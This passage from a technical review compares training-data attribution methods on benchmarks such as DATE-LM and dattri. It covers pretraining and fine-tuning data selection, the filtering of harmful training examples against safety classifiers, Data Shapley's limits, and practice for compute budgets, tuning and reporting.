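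The selection rule also affects the outcome. Taking the 100,000 highest-scoring passages could fill the training set with near-copies, so DATE-LM adds random noise to the scores before ranking them, a technique called *Gumbel-top-k*. A temperature setting controls the amount of noise. Near zero, the rule takes the top scores, and at high values it approaches random selection. Jiao and colleagues tried four temperatures and found that a bad choice could make an attribution method perform worse than random selection. The best temperature also differed between the two checkpoints.

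The table uses the best temperature for each method, which gives them a small advantage over random selection, where there is nothing to tune. Tuning every method is still fairer than tuning only one. According to Jiao and colleagues, the original comparison of MATES with Grad-Cos did not tune the temperature for Grad-Cos, which may have lowered its score. When both are tuned, they differ by at most 0.2 points.

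### Choosing fine-tuning data

The fine-tuning task starts with 200,000 examples from Tulu 3, a collection of instructions and responses. Each method selects 10,000 of them to prepare Llama 3.1-8B for one target test: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) or BBH (varied reasoning problems). The reference examples represent the target test, so this task avoids the mismatch between LAMBADA and the final tests.

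| Selection method | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average of three runs | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 |
| Random, lowest and highest run | 59.4–60.9 | 59.1–60.1 | 65.3–66.3 |
| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 |
| Similarity of representations | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 |
| RDS+ | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 |
| Grad-Cos | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |

Both gradient methods scored below the random average on all three tests. This is especially poor for LESS, which was designed for this task, but Jiao and colleagues ran it with one checkpoint instead of the original three so that it used the same compute as Grad-Cos. The best method overall was RDS+, a version of representation similarity that takes a weighted average over all of an example's tokens instead of using only the last one. It beat the best random run on MMLU by 1.5 points. Most of the other differences are no larger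 than those between random runs.

### Filtering harmful examples

The filtering task mixes unsafe examples from either ToxicChat (97 examples), XSTest-response (66) or JailbreakBench (70) into 10,000 harmless conversations from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot dialogues. The reference set has 10 or 30 further examples from the same dataset as the unsafe ones. A method ranks the training examples by their average score over the reference set, and the ranking is evaluated by the area under its precision–recall curve. A random ranking would score about 0.01.

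In a harder version, the training data also includes 66 to 121 safe examples that resemble the unsafe ones. Many are refusals, in which the model declines a request for harmful advice. Developers add such examples to make models safer, so deleting them could make a model less safe. The table gives averages over the three datasets. Wildguard and Llama Guard 3 are non-attribution baselines, language models trained to recognise harmful text.

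| Method | Without safe lookalikes | With safe lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wildguard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.269 | 0.253 |
| Similarity of representations, Pythia-1B | 0.672 | 0.498 |
| LESS, Pythia-1B | 0.704 | 0.515 |
| EK-FAC, Pythia-1B | 0.571 | 0.313 |
| Similarity of representations, Llama 3.1-8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS, Llama 3.1-8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
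| Grad-Cos, Llama 3.1-8B | 0.567 | 0.442 |

In the easier version, some attribution methods are competitive with the classifiers. On JailbreakBench, Grad-Cos and LESS ranked every unsafe example above all the safe ones with both of the smaller models, slightly better than Wildguard's score of 0.989. When the safe lookalikes were added, the best classifiers' scores barely dropped, while every attribution method fell well below them.

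Suppose a method ranked every unsafe example and every safe lookalike at the top, but in random order. Given the numbers of examples in these datasets, it would score about 0.45 on average. On Llama 3.1-8B, Grad-Cos and LESS did no better than this on average, which suggests that they responded mainly to the harmful request and its style. On XSTest, however, LESS scored 0.74, compared with 0.35 for the random order, so it distinguished many of the unsafe answers from the safe ones.

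A good classifier is therefore the better tool for known kinds of harm, and it also needs no reference set or access to the trained model. Attribution could be more useful for a problem that no classifier covers, such as odd model behavior that a developer notices only after training, but DATE-LM doesn't test that case.

Finding unsafe examples is also different from finding the ones that do the most harm. For each of four methods, Jiao and colleagues deleted the 30 highest-ranked examples, retrained the model, and had GPT-4o judge its answers to harmful requests. They tested only the version without lookalikes. Deleting the examples ranked highest by LESS led to the lowest rate of fully harmful answers for all three models on all three datasets. On Llama 3.1-8B with ToxicChat, the rate was 40.7% with no deletions, 29.3% after deleting the examples ranked highest by representation similarity,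 and 22.7% after doing the same for LESS. Yet representation similarity had identified the unsafe examples almost perfectly in that setting, scoring 0.989, while LESS scored only 0.499.

This resembles the removal test on FTRACE-TREX, where removing the sentences that stated a fact did not have the largest effect. But the individual rates are noisy. The same model gave fully harmful answers 32.0% of the time when trained on no unsafe examples, so deleting 30 examples probably doesn't explain the whole fall to 22.7%. Jiao and colleagues averaged over five sets of answers, which doesn't remove the variation between training runs.

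### Explaining what the model actually wrote

The filtering queries pair a harmful request with an answer from the dataset. Jiao and colleagues also tried using unsafe answers generated by Pythia-1B, which is closer to the usual meaning of attribution. With these answers, the score for LESS fell from 0.724 to 0.006 on XSTest and from 1.000 to 0.002 on JailbreakBench, no better than a random ranking. The other gradient methods failed in the same way.

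Jiao and colleagues suggest that the model's own answers produce noisy gradients. It is also possible that the hidden examples were not the main cause of those answers. On XSTest requests, Pythia-1B gave fully harmful answers 74% of the time after training with the unsafe examples and 62% of the time after training without them. It would have given most of these answers anyway, so a method that attributed them to other data could be right. The filtering task therefore tests whether a method can find training examples like those in the reference set, and a high score is weak evidence that the method can explain a model's behaviour.

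Formatting can also affect the scores. Jiao and colleagues note that prompt templates, the fixed text that marks where an instruction and a response begin, can obscure a method's contribution. Gradients and representations depend on the whole input, so the same example can get a different score in another template. DATE-LM uses a single template for its fine-tuning task, which makes the comparison consistent but doesn't show whether the ranking would be the same with a different template.

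### The leaderboard

DATE-LM has a public leaderboard where anyone can submit results, but it has attracted little outside use. In September 2025, Hugging Face's *DATE-LM (Data Attribution Evaluation in Language Models)* page listed it as "Sleeping", or inactive. In July 2026, DATE-LM's *Data Attribution Methods Leaderboards* still contained only methods from the original paper and a placeholder called "test", which had a score of 0.3 on every filtering dataset and ranked above OpenAI's moderation service.

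The leaderboard's pretraining ranking also differs from the paper's. At the earlier checkpoint, MATES is first in the paper but fourth on the leaderboard, behind representation similarity, Grad-Cos and the educational-value classifier. The leaderboard averages nine tests instead of seven, and some of its figures for MATES are different. The gaps between methods are so small that adding two tests can change which one ranks first.

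For filtering and fact tracing, the leaderboard ranks combinations of a method and a model. For example, LESS on Pythia-1B ranks above LESS on Llama 3.1-8B. Users can filter the entries by model, and should do so before comparing methods.

### Correct values and poor selections

Before DATE-LM, researchers in the neighbouring field of *data valuation* tested scores by their usefulness. Data valuation methods give each training example one score for its effect on a model's overall performance, instead of a separate score for each query. *OpenDataVal* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) compared eleven such methods, mostly using logistic regression trained on 1,000 examples. It tested how well the methods detected false labels and noisy inputs, and how removing or adding examples in order of value changed accuracy. No method was best at everything. Data-OOB, which checks each label against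 models that didn't train on it, was the best at finding false labels but no better than random in the removal test.

The best-known valuation method, *Data Shapley*, uses a formula from game theory for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. Let $v(S)$ be the accuracy of a model trained on the subset $S$ of a training set $N$ with $n$ examples. The value of example $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

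which averages the gain from adding the example to subsets of every size. The usual way to select $k$ examples is to take those with the $k$ highest values.

*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that choosing data by Data Shapley values can fail even when the values are exactly right. In the paper's example, three clients each own some training data, and the test questions cover three topics equally. In one case, each client has data on a different topic. In the other, clients 1 and 2 have the same data on two topics, and client 3 has data on the third.

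| Data used | Accuracy, one topic each | Accuracy, clients 1 and 2 identical |
|---|---|---|
| Client 1 or client 2 alone | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Client 3 alone | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Clients 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Clients 1 and 3, or 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Every client has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases. Someone choosing two clients can pick any pair in the first case but must include client 3 in the second, and can't tell from the values which case applies. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that if nothing limits how accuracy can depend on the training set, no rule that uses only the Shapley values can guarantee a better-than-random comparison of two subsets. They extend the result to other valuation methods, including leave-one-out effects.

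This is a worst-case result, and Data Shapley can do better on real datasets. Wang and colleagues also prove that if replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers accuracy, Data Shapley ranks the clean examples first and selects the best subset of that size. Their experiments fit both results. On clean data, Data Shapley did about as well as the average random subset, or worse. When they flipped many of the labels, it matched or beat the best of 50,000 random subsets.

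The selection rule causes much of the trouble on clean data. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, calculate a separate Shapley value for each validation example, the equivalent of a query here. Averaging these gives the ordinary Data Shapley values. Their method, NASH, keeps them separate and adds training examples one at a time, choosing at each step the one that most increases

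$$\sum_{q}-\exp\big(-\lambda\,s_q\big),$$

where $s_q$ is the sum of the selected examples' values for validation example $q$, and $\lambda$ is a setting. Once $s_q$ is high, raising it further adds little to the total.

Suppose training examples A and B each have a value of 3 for one query and 0 for another, while C has values of 0 and 2. Choosing the two examples with the highest average value selects A and B, which don't help with the second query. With $\lambda=1$, NASH selects A and then C. In experiments by Tian and colleagues, NASH beat random selection and ordinary Data Shapley at every subset size, for models from logistic regression to Llama-2-7B. They measured success by validation accuracy, which NASH is designed to maximise, so the gains on new data may be smaller. Even so, the same values gave a poor or a good selection depending on the selection rule.

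Deng and colleagues left data selection out of dattri's benchmark because of Wang and colleagues' finding, and kept only false-label detection as a practical test. This was reasonable for a library that compares the accuracy of attribution methods, since exact leave-one-out effects could score low on a selection test because the selected examples duplicate one another. DATE-LM's shared selection rule makes the comparison more even but doesn't solve this problem, because a single rule can suit some methods better than others.

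### Is usefulness the right standard?

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue that the field should judge attribution by its usefulness for pretraining decisions. A ranking of documents is useful only for the training run it was made for, because a model may have nothing left to learn from a document that once taught it something. In their proposed test, which differs from DATE-LM's, developers would find out why certain documents help, turn the answer into a selection rule that takes little compute, and try the rule on new data. Developers would then compare the rule with simpler ones at equal total compute, including the compute spent on attribution.

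Their paper contains no new experiments, but it discusses a study by Coalson and colleagues, who used EK-FAC to find the causes of toxic text in a small language model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Coalson and colleagues then scored individual tokens, subtracted the influence on non-toxic queries, and penalised about 2% of the tokens during training. This cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 with little loss of fluency, so the scores contained useful information that deleting whole documents did not use.

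Matlin and colleagues point out that this success doesn't settle their question. The tests on larger models reused tokens chosen from the same documents, so they don't show that the rule works on new text, or that it outperforms a low-compute toxicity classifier once the compute for EK-FAC is counted. DATE-LM's results don't settle the question either, because the methods it tests only rank documents. But they do show that the educational-value classifier is a strong alternative. It is already a reusable rule, needs no attribution, and adds only 7% to the compute of a short training run.

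A comparison at equal total compute also depends on how often developers reuse the rule. Suppose finding the rule takes ten times the compute of an ordinary training run, and applying it adds 7% to each run. If developers use it for only one run, the total is 11.07 times the compute of an ordinary run. If they use it for a hundred runs, the average is 1.17 times per run. Attribution could therefore compare poorly in a single experiment and still be worthwhile for a company that trains many models.

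A harder problem for the proposal is interpreting the results. Matlin and colleagues accept that a successful change to the data doesn't confirm the explanation behind it. A failure is ambiguous too, since either the explanation or the influence estimates could be wrong. To separate the two, they suggest comparing the estimates with the results of retraining small models. This is sensible, but it means their standard still needs the accuracy tests from earlier sections. Usefulness can show whether attribution is worth its compute for choosing data, but not whether the scores are correct.

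It is also the wrong standard for someone who wants to explain a past error. In Koh and Liang's hospital example, the scores traced a wrong prediction to four children in the training set. The obvious remedy was to add records of children who had not been readmitted, which selecting from the existing data could not do.

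## Running a fair comparison: method settings, computing budget and rankings

Attribution methods can rank differently even when the trained model, data and metric are the same, because each method has its own settings and most score better with more compute. dattri is a useful case to study because Deng and colleagues ran nine methods in six experimental settings in October 2024 and listed the values they tried for each method's own settings.

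### dattri's settings, models and results

In the table, TRAK-1, TRAK-10 and TRAK-50 are versions of TRAK that use one, ten and fifty trained models. CIFAR-2 contains only the cat and dog images from CIFAR-10, and MAESTRO is a collection of piano performances.

| Data and model | Parameters | Training examples / queries | Metrics | Best methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 7,840 | 5,000 / 500 | LOO, LDS, false labels | On LOO and LDS, influence functions, with TRAK-10 and TRAK-50 about level |
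| MNIST, three-layer network | 0.11 million | 5,000 / 500 | LOO, LDS, false labels | None on LOO; TRAK-50 on LDS |
| CIFAR-2, ResNet-9 | 4.83 million | 5,000 / 500 | LDS | TRAK with an ensemble |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 4.83 million | 5,000 / 500 | False labels | TRAK |
| Shakespeare, NanoGPT | 10.7 million | 3,921 / 435 | LDS | TRAK with an ensemble |
| MAESTRO, Music Transformer | 13.3 million | 5,000 / 178 | LDS | TRAK with an ensemble |

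The best method changes from influence functions in the first row to TRAK in the last. The ranking dates from 2024 and doesn't include EK-FAC or MAGIC. Deng and colleagues show the benchmark scores as charts and give exact figures only for runtime and memory.

They also released the retrained models, which saves other testers most of the compute. Each of the two MNIST models has 5,000 leave-one-out (LOO) retrainings, one per training example. Every setting also has 100 models trained on random halves of the data. The first 50 are for computing attribution scores, and the last 50 supply the outputs for the linear datamodeling score (LDS). This separation matters because a method with access to the last 50 could fit their random variation.

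dattri has only one retraining per deleted example and one model per LDS subset, so testers can't average out the retraining noise in either reference. The models for computing attribution scores have also seen only half of the data, just like the models that supply the ground truth. An ensemble of them may therefore predict the LDS outputs better than it would explain a model trained on everything.

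### How many models each method gets

On logistic regression, TRAK-1 did worse than influence functions, while TRAK-10 and TRAK-50 roughly matched them. In the three larger LDS settings, TRAK needed an ensemble to score clearly above zero. If Deng and colleagues had tested only TRAK-1, they would probably have concluded that no method works on larger networks.

Other methods can also use ensembles, by averaging their scores over several models. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution*, found that this improved influence functions, Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos on a three-layer MNIST network. Comparing TRAK-50 with single-model versions of other methods therefore mixes the effect of the method with the effect of averaging. Averaging probably doesn't explain TRAK's lead on the larger networks, because the same study found that the other three methods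 had no meaningful success there.

Giving every method the same number of models sounds like a simple solution, but testers count models in different ways. Park and colleagues ran TRAK on CIFAR-10 with 100 checkpoints, which they took from different numbers of training runs:

| Training runs | Checkpoints in total | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.355 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.350 |
| 6 | 100 | 0.340 |
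| 5 | 100 | 0.329 |

Using 5 runs instead of 100 reduced the score by only 7%. Shorter training runs also saved compute, but in a separate experiment with 100 models, cutting training from 25 epochs to 10 lowered the LDS from 0.308 to 0.265.

*Dropout ensembles* need even fewer training runs. Randomly switching off some of a trained model's units (10% in these experiments) gives a slightly different network each time, so one trained model can provide many ensemble members. In Deng and colleagues' ensemble study, TRAK with 5 trained models and dropout had a higher LDS than TRAK with 25 independent models in all three image settings. For the Music Transformer, one model with dropout beat 10 independent ones.

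A label such as "TRAK with five models" could mean five checkpoints from one run, five separate runs, or five runs with many dropout variants of each. A published result should include the number of training runs, checkpoints per run and variants per checkpoint.

### Which computing costs to count

In the ensemble study, Deng and colleagues divide the computing resources that attribution uses into *training time* for the models, *serving time* for computing the scores afterwards, and *storage* for the models' parameters. A technique may reduce only some of these. Dropout saves training time and storage, but computing gradients for each variant still adds to serving time. They halved TRAK's serving time by using the variants only for the probabilities in its formula, which don't require gradients.

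A *LoRA ensemble* reduces training time, serving time and parameter count by keeping one trained model and fine-tuning several small add-ons to it. On the Music Transformer, one model with three add-ons matched five independent models, with 78% less training time, 61% less serving time and 80% fewer parameters.

The next table gives dattri's runtimes in seconds on a GPU with 48 GB of memory. Conjugate gradients, LiSSA and Arnoldi are ways to approximate the inverse Hessian in influence functions.

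| Method | MNIST, three-layer network | CIFAR-2, ResNet-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions, explicit Hessian | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| Influence functions, conjugate gradients | 611 | Out of memory |
| Influence functions, LiSSA | 499 | Out of memory |
| Influence functions, Arnoldi | 456 | 733 |
| TracIn, 10 checkpoints | 86 | 2,250 |
| Grad-Dot | 9 | 227 |
| Representer points | 1 | 1 |
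| TRAK-1 | 2 | 37 |
| TRAK-10 | 14 | 316 |
| TRAK-50 | 68 | 1,549 |

These times almost certainly leave out training. The three-layer network trains for 50 epochs, or about 3,900 steps, which would be hard to finish in TRAK-1's two seconds. Including training could easily make TRAK-50 slower than TracIn on ResNet-9, even though it appears faster in these results. TRAK-50 uses 50 trained models, while a single training run can supply TracIn's ten checkpoints.

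Grad-Dot has a simpler formula than TRAK-1 but took five to six times as long, probably because TRAK reduces the dimension of the gradients before comparing them. Grad-Dot could do the same, so the difference comes from the implementation rather than the method.

Park and colleagues report both total time and number of trained models, arguing that training takes most of the computation for large models. The number of models doesn't depend on the hardware or the code, but it leaves out the time spent computing attributions with the trained models. Grad-Dot and LiSSA can each work with one model, yet on MNIST LiSSA took 55 times as long as Grad-Dot.

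Whether training time or serving time matters more depends on the user. A company that wants to explain the outputs of a large model it has already trained can't train the 49 more that TRAK-50 needs, even if TRAK-50 would then compute its scores quickly. Someone with a small model and thousands of queries can easily do the extra training and will care more about serving time.

### When a method runs out of time or memory

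dattri's charts have a red cross for each method that exceeded the time or memory budget. A missing score could mean that the method is impractical, but it could also mean that the tester's hardware was slightly too small. The Hessian of the three-layer network has about 12 billion entries. At four bytes each, they take up 48 gigabytes, the whole memory of the graphics processor, before any attempt to invert the matrix.

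A benchmark can accidentally report a missing result as a bad one. dattri's summary table marks influence functions with an explicit Hessian as "similar to random" on neural networks for all three metrics, but the runtime table shows that this version ran out of memory on both networks it lists. The method seems to have been marked as a failure without producing any scores. If so, the finding that all nine methods fail on LOO for the three-layer network is based on results from only eight.

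The main text and the runtime table are also inconsistent about Arnoldi, a variant of influence functions. The text describes influence functions and their variants as infeasible on ResNet-9, but the table shows Arnoldi finishing there in about 12 minutes, a third of the time TracIn took.

How a benchmark treats missing results can decide which method ranks first. Suppose method A scores 0.6 and 0.1 in two small settings and runs out of memory in three larger ones. Method B scores 0.5 and 0.3 in the small settings and 0.2 in each of the larger ones.

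| Rule for missing results | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out of the average | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Count them as zero | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Compare only settings where both methods finished | 0.35 | 0.40 |

When method A runs out of memory on settings that method B can finish, leaving those settings out of A's score favors A, because they are the hardest. Scoring them as zero treats a lack of memory as a lack of accuracy. Comparing accuracy only on the settings both methods finished is fair, but it leaves out larger models, where method B may be the only option. The best approach is to leave the table cell empty, state whether time or memory ran out and what the limit was, and compare accuracy only where both methods finished.

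### Cut-down versions of methods

Testers often run a reduced form of a method rather than report no result for it. In quanda's Tiny ImageNet demonstration, Bareeva and colleagues applied influence functions and TracIn only to the last layer to keep computing time manageable. They followed advice from the original papers on those methods, but acknowledge that this worsens the scores. They also ran TRAK on a single model.

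These reductions don't affect all methods equally. Representer points never uses more than the last layer, so it was the only one of the four methods run in full. The other three used less information or fewer models than their designers intended, so a lead for representer points in that demonstration would be weak evidence that it is the better method.

Reduced versions can also become nearly the same method. For a last layer without bias terms, one checkpoint and a constant step size, TracIn's score for a training example is proportional to

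$$(r^\top r')\,(f^\top f'),$$

where $f$ again stands for features and $r$ for probabilities minus labels, and the primes mark the training example. Representer points also multiplies $f^\top f'$ by a weight, so a benchmark that compares the two tests only the weights. It can't show whether following the gradients through the whole network would have helped.

Testers should label results for a reduced version of a method with its full name, including the reductions, such as "TracIn, last layer, one checkpoint". They can also run the full and reduced versions on a small network where both are feasible. If the scores are similar, the reduced version is a more credible substitute on the large network, although the gap between the two could still grow with network depth.

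### Tuning the settings

Many methods have numerical settings with no obvious correct value. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested how much these settings matter. It used dattri's implementations for the three-layer network on MNIST, ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2 and GPT-2 on WikiText-2, and measured the LDS with 50 retrained models.

Most methods were sensitive to at least one setting. For influence functions with conjugate gradients, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. A change of this size can reverse a ranking. The best values also varied with the data and model. In one experiment, a checkpoint from the fifth epoch gave the best LDS on MNIST but a poor one on CIFAR-2.

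Settings can also interact. Park and colleagues noticed that TRAK's LDS could fall when they shrank the gradients less, which is odd because longer gradients preserve more information. Wang and colleagues traced this to damping, which TRAK leaves at zero by default. TRAK did badly with gradients of 8,192 numbers and little damping, but longer gradients gave better scores once the damping was well chosen. A tester who chose the gradient length before the damping could end up with gradients that are too short.

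### Why tuning on the ground truth flatters a method

Deng and colleagues describe their tuning for dattri as mild, enough to keep each method numerically stable. The appendix adds that each published result is the best over a range of settings. The number of combinations they tried was:

| Method | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Representer points | 12 |
| Influence functions, explicit Hessian, conjugate gradients or Arnoldi | 6 for each |
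| Influence functions, LiSSA | 2 |
| TRAK | 2 |
| TracIn, Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos | None listed |

The setting with the best score may have won partly by luck. If several settings were equally good and their measured scores had independent errors, the highest of six scores would be about 1.3 standard errors too high on average, and the highest of two about 0.6. In practice, the errors are correlated because every setting is scored against the same retrained models, so this effect is probably small in dattri.

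A larger problem is that users can't tune this way. To find the damping value with the best LDS, a user would have to retrain the model on dozens of subsets, which is the work that attribution methods are supposed to avoid. Tuning a method on the ground truth shows how well it can do with ideal settings. If the right damping triples the score, users who have to guess the value may get a much lower score.

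The unequal search also favours some methods. Deng and colleagues tried only two options for TRAK, both for the length of its gradients. Wang and colleagues' results suggest it might have scored even better with its damping tuned as well.

Testers who want to tune a method can split the ground truth, for example by using 20 of dattri's 50 scoring models to choose the settings and the other 30 to measure the result, with different queries for each step. This keeps settings that did well by luck in the first step from inflating the result, but retraining the 20 models still counts toward the method's computing budget.

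Wang and colleagues propose a rule for choosing the damping strength $\lambda$ without any retraining. For a query whose output has gradient $g$, they calculate

$$\xi=\frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1\,t_3}},\qquad t_k=g^\top(F+\lambda I)^{-k}F\,g,$$

where $F$ is a stand-in for the Hessian built from the training gradients. In a direction where $F$ has the eigenvalue $\sigma$, the method multiplies the gradient by $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$. The value of $\xi$ is a weighted average of these multipliers divided by their root mean square. It approaches 1 when $\lambda$ is so large that all the multipliers are nearly equal, as in Grad-Dot. It is low when a few directions with tiny eigenvalues have much larger multipliers than the rest.

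The rule is to average $\xi$ over a set of queries and pick the $\lambda$ that brings the average closest to 0.5. In six settings, from logistic regression to the Music Transformer, this gave a much better LDS than no damping and often came close to the best possible value. It also worked for TRAK. Setting $\lambda$ to a fixed quantile of the eigenvalues is simpler but didn't work consistently.

The rule is only partly backed by proof. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the LDS rises with $\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is small, but the target of 0.5 comes from experience with these same settings. Targets of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well, so the exact number doesn't seem critical. The rule covers only damping, and they tested it only on the LDS.

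### Reporting a result

A single score doesn't show most of these choices, so testers should plot each method's score against the amount of computing it uses, as Park and colleagues did for TRAK. Any method that can use more models or checkpoints should have several points on the plot. Readers can then see which method is best at each budget, including when one method leads with a single model and another leads with ten.

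An entry in the accompanying table might read: "TRAK, 10 training runs, last checkpoint of each, all layers, gradients projected to 2,048 dimensions, no damping; LDS 0.21, 95% interval 0.18 to 0.24; 316 seconds on one A40, plus training." The LDS and interval are invented.

The interval should cover every source of variation that could change the result. Park and colleagues calculated theirs by repeatedly resampling the training subsets. For dattri, Deng and colleagues repeated the LDS with five seeds for the attributed model, then with five new sets of training subsets. The variation was small except for methods with scores near zero. Neither check covers the choice of queries, so testers should resample the queries too.

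When two methods are tested on the same queries, a confidence interval for the difference between their scores is more informative than a separate interval for each. Suppose the methods average 0.30 and 0.29 on 500 queries, with a standard deviation of 0.15 between queries and a correlation of 0.8 between the two methods' scores. If the tester treats the scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is 0.0095, about the size of the gap. If the tester subtracts the scores query by query, the standard error is 0.0042, less than half the gap. But all 500 queries use the same retrained models, so the tester also has to resample the training subsets before trusting the gap.

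Every comparison also needs random scores, which quanda's demonstration included, and a baseline that isn't an attribution method, such as a plain similarity search. None of dattri's nine methods is a similarity search, so we can't tell from its results whether TRAK's ensemble on the Music Transformer beats a search for similar-sounding passages. Leaving out this baseline is a serious flaw on text, since BM25, a keyword search, beat most gradient methods on CATT.

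Finally, a benchmark shouldn't average unlike metrics into one number. Random scores get about 0 on LOO and LDS but 0.5 on dattri's false-label test. Suppose one method has an LDS of 0.05 and a false-label score of 0.95, while another has 0.35 and 0.60. The averages are 0.50 and 0.475, so the first method wins although it hardly predicts the results of retraining. Averaging ranks avoids the difference in scale, but the result still depends on which settings the benchmark includes. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem in feature attribution, which scores the parts of an input instead of the training examples. On their Meta-Rank benchmark, the ranking of eight methods varied widely with the network, the dataset and the test procedure.
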